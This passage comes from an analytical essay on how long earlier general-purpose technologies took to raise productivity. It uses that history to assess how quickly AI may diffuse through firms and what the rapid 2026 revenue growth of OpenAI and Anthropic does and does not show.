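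Finally, people had to learn new ways of working. An engineer could attach a motor to an old shaft in days, but a company had to design a different factory, and often build a new one, to get the full benefit of unit drive. It also needed workers who could read instructions, adapt to changing routines and run the machines reliably, because one mistake could now hold up the whole line. David and Wright suggest that American industry benefited here from the spread of high schools in the decades before the 1920s.

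### Trial and error in French cotton mills

The best direct evidence for slow learning comes from an older technology, mechanized cotton spinning. Until the late eighteenth century, most cotton spinners worked at home with a wheel that made one thread at a time. The new machines spun many threads at once but needed water or steam power, so employers had to bring workers together in factories. Nobody yet knew how to design or run a cotton mill.

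*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares surveys of French mills from 1806 and 1840. It finds that productivity rose by 82%, even though all the mills in the first survey already had the new machines. In 1806, many mills were far less productive than the best ones. Most of the later growth came from these weak mills closing and better-designed ones replacing them.

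The early mills had problems that no one had solved before. A building had to be wide enough for one person to work two spinning machines placed back to back, strong enough to withstand their vibration, and bright enough for spinners to see the thread. Gas lamps provided light but could set fire to the cotton dust. Pay was also harder to set than it had been for home spinners, whom merchants could pay by the piece. In a mill the whole production line set the pace, so one person's output was hard to measure. British employers took about two generations to settle on an efficient pay system.

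To separate reorganisation from other kinds of progress, Juhász and colleagues also studied ironworks and paper mills. These industries adopted new technology over the same period, but they had worked in large plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into them. Productivity rose by 68% in metallurgy and 33% in paper, with strong and weak plants improving together. Cotton was the only one of the three industries where growth came mostly from replacing the worst plants. That is better evidence of how hard it was to reorganise than cotton's 82% gain, since metallurgy gained almost as much without reorganising.

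Other details support this explanation. Early owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the shape of a mill almost at random, but later mills were much more alike in design. In 1806, mills near highly productive ones did better than others, probably because owners copied their neighbours. This advantage had disappeared by 1840. In the early period, newer mills were more productive than older ones, even after Juhász and colleagues allowed for their newer machinery. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have been ahead because they had more practice.

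### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock argue that when a general-purpose technology arrives, measured productivity dips and later rises, following a J-curve. This happens because businesses invest in new procedures, training and software that statisticians don't fully count.

A simple economy of 100 workers shows how this happens. Each worker makes one unit of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them stop making goods to redesign how everyone works. They go back to making goods in year 3, when the new system produces a little more than the old one.

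| Year | Workers making goods | Goods produced | Uncounted investment | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 104 | 0 | 1.04 |

The number of workers and the amount of physical capital never change, so growth accounting counts every change in output as a change in TFP. Measured TFP falls by 10% in year 1 and rises by almost 16% in year 3.

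Both figures are wrong. In years 1 and 2 the economy still produced 100 units a year, including 10 units of investment in the redesign. In year 3 the four extra units were a 20% return on the 20 units invested, but statisticians counted them as a gain that required no investment. If they had counted the investment, they would have found no change in TFP at any point.

A formula gives the size of the error in the general case. Let *w* be uncounted investment as a share of everything the economy produces, and *s* the share of income that comes from the accumulated stock of such investment. If labour and physical capital are constant, then

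measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = *s* × (growth of the stock) − *w* × (growth of uncounted investment − growth of measured output).

The second term is larger early on, when businesses are rapidly increasing their investment but have accumulated little capital. If uncounted investment makes up 5% of output and grows by 20% a year while measured output grows by 2%, this term lowers measured productivity growth by 0.05 × 18, or 0.9 percentage points a year. The first term is larger later. If the accumulated stock earns 8% of income and grows by 5% a year, and new investment only keeps pace with output, measured productivity growth is 0.4 points too high.

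The J-curve could explain why the statistics look bad while businesses are making changes that will later raise productivity. But a dip alone doesn't show that a rise will follow, because a business that wastes money on a failed reorganisation produces the same dip. Economists also have to estimate the uncounted investment indirectly, for example from the gap between what investors will pay for a company and what its buildings and machines are worth. That gap may also reflect monopoly profits or an overheated stock market.

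### First use, wide use and productivity

People who cite the historical delays often mix up three lags. The lag to first use ends when someone in a country uses the technology. The lag to wide use ends when a large share of potential users have it. The lag to productivity ends when national or industry statistics show a substantial gain.

| Technology | Starting point | Wide use | Largest effect on productivity growth |
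|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | As much power as water by 1830, after about 60 years | 1850–1870, after 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity in American factories | New York generating station, 1881 | Half of factory power by 1919, after just under 40 years | 1919–1929, after about 40 to 50 years |
| Computers in the United States | First commercial machines, about 1951, or microprocessor, 1971 | Depends on the measure | 1996–2001, after 45 to 50 or 25 to 30 years |

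Steam took decades longer to raise productivity than to come into wide use, while electricity took almost the same time to do both. The gap for steam would be smaller if wide use were dated later than 1830, when steam was still rare outside a few industries.

International comparisons mostly concern the first lag. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They estimated when each technology arrived from the shape of its later growth, because use rises steeply just after arrival and then more gradually. By this method, steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Because the average measures arrival and includes many countries that were far behind the leaders, it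 does not show how long a technology takes to become common in a rich country.

In an earlier version of the study (2008), Comin and Hobijn put the average delay at 47 years and found that newer technologies reached countries sooner after their invention. A technology invented ten years later than another arrived with a delay about 4.3 years shorter. This trend goes back two centuries, long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn had to discard about a third of their estimates, mostly because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

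*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent ones.

| Technology | Year of invention in the study | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
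| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Fink and colleagues probably underestimate the lags for the newest technologies. Their data end in 2023, so they could not have observed a 40-year delay for a technology invented in 2009. They also measure 4G use by how many people live within range of a network, a number that rises when a phone company upgrades its masts, whether or not anyone has found a productive use for the connection. Solar power and electric cars took decades despite being fairly recent, which suggests that cost and infrastructure matter more than the date of invention.

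The date a technology arrives in a country is also a poor guide to how much people use it afterwards. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures the two separately for 25 technologies. Over two centuries, poorer countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how quickly they obtained new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western countries, after allowing for differences in income. Mobile networks may be an exception. Fink and colleagues found no such gap for 3G and 4G, but here too they measured coverage rather than use.

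### How far to trust the record

Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and economists did not pick them at random. Steam, electricity and computers are famous because they eventually changed the economy, so studying only these three leaves out technologies that people expected to change it but that never did. David chose electricity because its slow start resembled that of computers, so it isn't independent evidence that such delays are normal.

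It isn't clear which technologies belong on the list. David and Wright note that other scholars have counted lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering as general-purpose technologies, and they doubt that there have been so many separate revolutions. Choosing different technologies could make the average delay longer or shorter.

The starting dates are also a matter of choice. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than 50 years before Watt's patent, so counting from them would make steam's delay about 140 to 160 years. Counting from the high-pressure boiler of the 1840s would cut it to less than 30 years. Starting with Newcomen includes decades in which engineers were still inventing a useful engine, while starting in the 1840s leaves out most of the time they spent improving it.

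The most-quoted figure for electricity, a 40-year delay, rests largely on statistics for whole industries. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that economists have little information about individual American factories because the original census returns were lost. The study fills part of the gap with reports from North Carolina for 1905 to 1926. Without such records, economists can show that productivity surged while factories were switching to electricity, but they struggle to separate the effect of electricity from those of higher wages, the end of mass immigration and the recovery from the war.

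## Do the old delays apply to AI?

AI has already skipped one of the old delays, because anyone with a phone can try a new model on the day a company releases it. It is less clear whether AI will skip the longer delay in which organisations change how they work. Electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories, and some computer scientists expect AI to take decades too. Others expect AI to become capable enough to join a firm much as a new employee does. Americans have started using AI faster than they took up the personal computer, but they still use it in only a small share of their working hours.

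### The case for decades

The best-known case for long delays is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy on a "timescale of decades" as it passes through four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises. The examples come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

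| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as a better way to train models | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor |
| Adoption | People and firms choose the products and learn to use them | Individuals making simple apps |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the products | Extreme personalisation |

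Different constraints limit the speed of each stage. A developer may need months to train a better model, but a hospital that wants to use it may have to wait for a regulator, renegotiate its insurance and retrain its staff. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise are obvious.

Safety is another limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside organisations. That takes time, and few customers want to bear the expensive mistakes a system makes as it learns. A bad research report from an agent wastes an hour, but a bad purchase wastes the user's money. Narayanan thinks this difference explains much of where agents already work.

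Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model can't remove most of these limits, because they lie outside the AI. Some readers had come to agree with them after finding GPT-5 disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor called this reasoning a mistake, because their theory predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly.

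That makes the theory compatible with any news about capabilities, just as optimists can explain away any failure by blaming a hobble they don't name. But Narayanan has said what would change his mind. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked him to imagine AI companies letting their own systems lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence against his view. He would also find it convincing if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.

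Critics also ask what happens if AI begins to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a self-improving AI would still face the same external limits, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement brings a sudden break. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. The logic is sound, but a business planning for the next five years mainly needs to know whether the effects will be gradual.

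Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed later argument is about programming. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering software that people will be accountable for. AI has greatly sped up the building, but coding took up between 9% and 61% of developers' time in the studies they cite. They argue that better AI won't shrink the other two parts, because people will hand over the decisions that AI can make and move on to harder ones.

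This seems too strong for delivery. Engineers spend some of that time checking code because models are unreliable, and more reliable models would need less checking. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even then, societies could use law and professional norms to keep people accountable. But they call their framework as much a prescription as a prediction, and a firm or country that chose to supervise its AI less would move faster than they expect.

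### The case for years

The cost of equipment and power held back steam and electricity. It matters much less for AI, because most offices already have the computers and internet connections AI needs.

At one elite college, 80% of students were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) suggests that this happened because students could use it free on devices they already had, and because one chat window replaced several tools. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) adds that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training. But students need no one's approval to use AI, and a bad answer usually harms only the student who relied on it, so the college's adoption rate doesn't show how fast AI will spread through an organization with more barriers, such as a bank.

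AI also improves while people are adopting it. A factory that bought a motor in 1900 had the same motor in 1905, while a ChatGPT subscriber gets better models without doing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of slow diffusion illustrates this. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users were using one on any given day. Most had been held back by having to choose these models from a menu. GPT-5 removed that step by switching thinking on automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the use of thinking then rose dramatically.

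The same steady improvement can also slow firms down, because a manager who expects a much better model next year may put off redesigning anything around this year's.

Finally, AI may help to install itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. This is already partly plausible, because much integration work is programming, such as getting an old accounts package to share its data, and the Bun port showed that AI can rewrite a large program when it has the old one to check against. But an agent can't grant itself access to the payroll or make two departments agree on whose customer list is correct. Owners of French cotton mills had the machines by 1806 but still needed decades to learn how to organise a mill.

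### Could AI join a firm like a remote worker?

Aschenbrenner accepts in *Situational Awareness* that integrating AI is laborious, and for that reason he expects a jump in its economic value. A firm using an agent that can do only parts of a job has to change its workflows and build connecting software, work he calls "schlep". A "drop-in remote worker" would require far less of this. The firm would give it an email account and access to the usual software, introduce it to the work, and assign it projects that take weeks. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may well finish such an AI before firms have finished integrating its predecessors. Firms would then gain much of the value they had yet to get from the earlier models at the same time as the value of the new one.

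A made-up example shows why a firm might wait. An insurer could spend £300,000 over two years fitting today's agents into its claims department, then save £200,000 a year until a drop-in worker makes the system obsolete.

| Drop-in worker arrives after | Savings from the project | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £0 | £300,000 loss |
| 3.5 years | £300,000 | Break even |
| 5 years | £600,000 | £300,000 gain |

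An insurer that expects the drop-in worker within three years should not start the project. If many firms reason this way, AI adoption will seem slow until shortly before it becomes very fast. The example understates the value of early integration, since cleaned-up records and clearer procedures would also help the later system.

The first premise, that firms take longer to integrate AI than developers take to improve it, has held up well. Developers began removing two of Aschenbrenner's three hobbles within five months of his essay. Yet the share of McKinsey's survey respondents who saw any effect from AI on profit barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

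The claim that a drop-in worker would need little integration is more doubtful. It could avoid some of the custom connections that agents need today by working through the screen. But a model that doesn't learn from practice would have to repeat much of its onboarding for every project, and a bank would still have to decide who pays for its mistakes.

Published demonstrations can hide this preparation. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in fees. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that, by Google's own account, the prompt grew to many thousands of lines. The agents also ran in a scaffold with specialised roles and a separate agent to prevent cheating. The price does not include the time people spent writing the prompt, work that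 a drop-in worker is supposed to make unnecessary.

Even an AI that needed no integration might bring only modest gains at first. Adding it to an unchanged firm would be like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shafts. The firm would save on salaries, but a contract would still wait eight days for a signature. The larger gains would come from reorganising the firm. Unlike an electric motor, AI can help design the new arrangement, although managers would still have to agree to it.

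The idea of a jump also depends on AI becoming able to do many jobs at about the same time. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose very fast, but agents became useful for some freelance projects well before others. If whole occupations follow the same pattern, AI's economic value would rise steeply over several years instead of jumping. Aschenbrenner wrote only that the increase could be "somewhat discontinuous", and he acknowledged that regulation might slow AI's spread in medicine and law.

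### Trying AI, using it and reorganising around it

In August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes their study's figure for personal computers, which had reached 20% of adults after three years. According to the Anthropic report, the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

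Such comparisons favour AI, because a personal computer was a major purchase and ChatGPT was free. They also count anyone who uses AI at all. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

| What is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Any use | 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023 |
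| Amount of use | US employees averaged 1.8 hours a week around the end of 2025 |
| Reorganisation | One organisation in four had changed how it works to make the most of AI |

These results come from different surveys, so the drop from one row to the next is approximate. Still, a person can start using AI in an afternoon, while few firms can change a department that quickly.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on which firms a survey covers. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found in May 2025 that only a small minority of American firms used AI. Use was most common in large firms and in fields such as information technology, while most builders, wholesalers and small businesses had not started. Less than a year later, Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI. Some of the difference is probably real growth, but a survey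 that counts a two-person building firm and a bank equally will give a lower figure than one that reaches mostly larger employers.

In medicine, AI use can be widespread without changing the work much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes, which a doctor can adopt without changing how anyone makes a medical decision. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

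### Driverless cars

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an early criticism of Aschenbrenner, pointed out that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was only 90% accurate. Waymo's driverless taxis are far more reliable, but they have still run into the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). But California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end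 of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The two parts of this record are compatible, because an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway. Regulators may also react more strongly to a mistake that few human drivers would make, especially when every car in the fleet runs similar software and could repeat it. A fault in that software may justify stopping the whole fleet, whereas a person who drives around a police car can lose only their own licence.

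The case suggests that a good safety record doesn't guarantee permission to expand. It also shows that a regulator can slow a technology without stopping it. On November 18, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Office work should usually face weaker limits than driving, where a bad decision can kill someone within seconds, because a colleague can correct a bad draft before it is sent. The comparison with driving is closest for agents that make payments, change medical records or take other actions that are hard to reverse.

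### How much the speed of adoption matters

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share of eventual users at time *t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *m* is the date at which half of the eventual users have adopted and *k* sets the speed. On this curve, the ratio of users to those who have yet to adopt grows by the same factor, e^*k*, every year. That ratio is 1 to 9 when 10% have adopted and 9 to 1 when 90% have, an 81-fold increase. The time from 10% to 90% is therefore ln(81)/*k*, or about 4.39/*k*.

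If the spread from 10% to 90% takes 30 years, *k* is about 0.15, compared with about 0.55 if it takes 8 years. The table only shows calculations from assumed speeds and doesn't forecast which speed is likely.

| Years after the 10% mark | Share with a 30-year spread | Share with an 8-year spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 8 | 26% | 90% |
| 15 | 50% | Over 99% |

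The slow curve takes 15 years to get from the 10% mark to the half-way point, and the fast one takes 4. The two already differ by about 5 points after one year, so a large annual survey could tell them apart early, provided it measured the right thing.

Estimates of how fast AI will spread depend heavily on which use is measured. If everyone eventually adopts it, the rise in American employees' use of AI from 20% to 40% in two years implies that it would take about 9 years to spread. The rise in doctors' use of chatbots for second opinions, from 11% to 12% in one year, implies that this use would take about 45 years. Neither estimate is a reliable prediction, because each rests on two survey results, and a one-point rise could easily be sampling error. The doctors' figures also predate most of the progress in AI since 2024.

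Richer data have a similar weakness. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted another S-shaped curve to several technologies and found that language models grew fastest. But they were also at the earliest stage, when it is hardest to tell from the data where a curve will level off. A curve for people who use AI also doesn't show how fast firms will reorganise. If a change moved at the doctors' pace, a forecast using the speed from the employees' figures would put the half-way point about 18 years too early.

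## How fast is AI revenue growing, and what does it show?

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $2 billion a year at the end of 2023 and almost $120 billion a year by late 2026. Three-quarters of the increase came in 2026. Most forecasters had expected less, even though growth slowed in the second half of the year. Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI soon after it becomes useful to them, but it is a poor measure of how much they gain.

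### Annualised revenue

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, or "run rate", which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than actual sales over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualised revenue of about $9 billion, but its sales for the year were only $4.59 billion because it was far smaller in January.

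Companies calculate annualised revenue differently. OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The figure is less meaningful when it is projected from a shorter period. Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that OpenAI's finance chief said its advertising business reached a $3 billion run rate on Cyber Monday. That is about $8 million on one of the busiest shopping days of the year, and she warned against overselling it.

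Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public lists actual sales of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). An amended filing lists sales of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

The table's figures for the months in between come from company statements and news reports. The mid-2025 figures are from Efrati's *‘AI Native’ Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue*, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) and Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025). OpenAI's 2023 figure is calculated backward from Epoch AI's estimated growth rate. Most figures after mid-2025 are from Willison, Hindustan Times, Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion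 lower than reported* and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI, annualised ($ billion) | Anthropic, annualised ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About 2 | – |
| 2024 | 6 | – |
| May 2025 | 10 | 3 |
| July–August 2025 | 13 | 4 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 9 |
| February 2026 | – | 14 |
| April 2026 | – | 30 |
| May 2026 | – | 47 |
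| July–August 2026 | 40 | 65 |
| Third-quarter sales × 4 | 40 | 68 |
| End of September 2026 | Nearly 50 | – |
| End of November 2026 | 50 | – |

Anthropic's quarterly sales grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's sales grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, but its annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months.

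### Counting each sale once

Adding up AI companies' revenue can easily count the same money twice. Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding app, and the app's maker spends $12 of that on Claude. The app maker reports $20 of revenue and Anthropic reports $12, for a total of $32, although the customer paid only $20. The Information's database of AI start-ups includes both model makers and app makers such as Cursor. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 89% of the revenue in it, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*, but the other companies probably pay them some of the remaining 11%.

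Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic made 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 through cloud providers' marketplaces and includes them in its revenue, while OpenAI leaves out its cloud partners' sales. In September 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached nearly $70 billion. That was about $20 billion more than OpenAI's own figure, mainly because someone had tried to restate its revenue by Anthropic's method. Measured that way, OpenAI was about level with Anthropic, so Anthropic's apparent lead is largely due to the difference in accounting.

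Adding up only OpenAI's and Anthropic's own revenue figures avoids most double counting but leaves out Google and every Chinese company. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much as those two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By the count Todd used, the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, underestimated revenue.

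| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, both companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion annualised | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*, largest company, September 2026 | $38 billion annualised | About $65 billion |
| Anthropic, its own 2026 sales | Over $15 billion | $33 billion in nine months |
| OpenAI, its own 2026 sales | $30 billion | On course for about $34 billion |
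| Todd, frontier AI revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion annualised | Almost $120 billion in November |
| OpenAI, its own fourth quarter | Just over $60 billion annualised | $50 billion in November |

The companies predicted their 2026 sales in autumn 2025, and sceptics thought even those predictions were too high, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* (2026). The $34 billion figure for OpenAI assumes sales of about $5 billion in the first quarter and $12.5 billion in the fourth, as its run rates imply.

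Anthropic's revenue also grew faster than extrapolation predicted. Early in 2026, Epoch AI called it aggressive to forecast that the company would keep growing 10-fold a year, since growth that fast often slows as a company gets bigger. At that rate, revenue would have risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $34 billion by the end of July, but it reached $65 billion.

Todd's own forecast, however, now looks much too high, as does OpenAI's most recent one. Although forecasts made in 2025 tended to be too low, projecting the growth of spring 2026 forward would have given too high a figure.

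Anthropic's sales went from $41 million a year to $17 billion a quarter in under three years, and customers began paying for better agents within months. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that revenue must lag far behind ability. But the long delays with electricity were delays in productivity. Anthropic can sell plenty of tokens to a firm that has not reorganised, just as a power company could sell plenty of electricity to a factory that still used its old drive shafts. Fast revenue growth is therefore compatible with the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

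### What revenue leaves out

AI companies' revenue leaves out the value that customers keep. For example, an accountant who pays $20 a month for a tool that saves $500 of work a month gains $480 that doesn't appear in the AI company's accounts. Only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The other 91.5% add nothing to subscription revenue, however much they benefit, though OpenAI now earns some advertising revenue from them.

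Revenue also understates growth in use when prices fall. If the price of a task drops by 90% and customers buy five times as many tasks, revenue halves even though AI is doing five times the work. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, its sales would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The effect can be much larger over longer periods. An OpenAI employee quoted in CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* said that model prices had fallen by 99% in 18 months. If so, customers would have had to buy 100 times as much to keep revenue level.

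In other cases revenue overstates value, because an AI company gets paid for a failed trial as well as a successful one. El País' *A pesar de lo que parece, entre las promesas de la IA* cites an MIT study which found that 95% of firms that had tried AI had got no value from it. That figure refers to custom-built systems that had not got beyond the pilot stage after six months. The study did not measure the benefit of personal chatbot accounts, which employees used at about 90% of the firms, so the 95% figure is much too pessimistic as a measure of AI's value at work. It does show that firms can spend a lot on AI before they get anything back, as the surveys of company profits also suggest.

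Repeat spending is better evidence that customers find AI useful. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who spent $100 as a group a year earlier now spend roughly $900, including those who left. Many customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). They seem unlikely to spend so much more on something they think is useless, though they could still be wrong about what they gain, as the programmers METR studied were.

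### What could be inflating it

**Subsidies.** A company can raise its revenue by selling below cost. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Some of that spending went to research and training future models, so OpenAI may not be losing money on each answer it sells.

Judging by Anthropic's accounts, subsidy is a weak explanation for its growth. Its spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In the third quarter, its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, was 15%. With those costs included, it lost $567 million on $17 billion of sales.

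Investors inflate an AI company's revenue only if they buy its models with money they would not otherwise have spent. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, which critics often mention, inflates Nvidia's sales instead, because OpenAI then buys computing capacity that uses Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Google could be inflating Anthropic's revenue, since they invest in it, supply its computing and resell its models. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any are investors.

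Some AI developers pay to use Claude so they can train their own models on its answers. Anthropic is trying to limit this practice and has not said how much revenue it brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If Anthropic succeeds, it will lose that revenue.

According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly to Claude's popular coding tool. Programmers can check an agent's work more easily than people in other professions, so sales to programmers don't show that other professions will soon pay as much.

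### How far could the growth continue?

One way to see how unusual this growth is would be to extend it until AI revenue equals everything that the world's workers earn. Total labour income is roughly $60 trillion a year, or about half of world output. OpenAI's $50 billion and four times Anthropic's third-quarter sales come to about $118 billion. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(60,000 / 118) ≈ 9.

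The two companies' combined quarterly sales rose from about $4.8 billion to $27 billion in the year to September 2026, doubling about every five months. The table compares that pace with doubling every year.

| Doublings | Combined revenue | If it doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $118 billion | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| 3 | $0.9 trillion | February 2028 | November 2029 |
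| 6 | $7.6 trillion | May 2029 | November 2032 |
| 9 | $60 trillion | August 2030 | November 2035 |

The dates depend heavily on the growth rate but very little on the estimate of labour income. If the true labour income were twice as high, the dates in the last row would move by only five months or a year. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that the podcaster Rob Wiblin did a similar calculation from three months of Anthropic's growth earlier in 2026, and found that the company's revenue would equal world output by early 2028. Twyman calls this figure impossible and uses it to show why such extrapolations fail.

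Growth should slow long before revenue reaches the level in the table's last row, partly because of the computing required. If computing still took 55% of revenue, $60 trillion of sales would require $33 trillion of computing a year, more than a quarter of current world output. Anthropic is already short of capacity, and in the third quarter it paid so much extra for short-term computing that it returned to an operating loss.

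Competition could also slow revenue growth. If several companies sell AI that can do a bookkeeper's job, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the model, which may be a small fraction of the bookkeeper's salary. AI could then do a large share of the world's work while its makers earned far less than the wages it replaced, so a slowdown in revenue would not prove that AI had stopped taking on new work. New customers will also be harder to find, since more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic.

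Investors seem to have expected a slowdown too. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in spring 2026 made sense if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue would need to double only about every year and a half from its current level to get there.

### Did better coding agents cause the jump?

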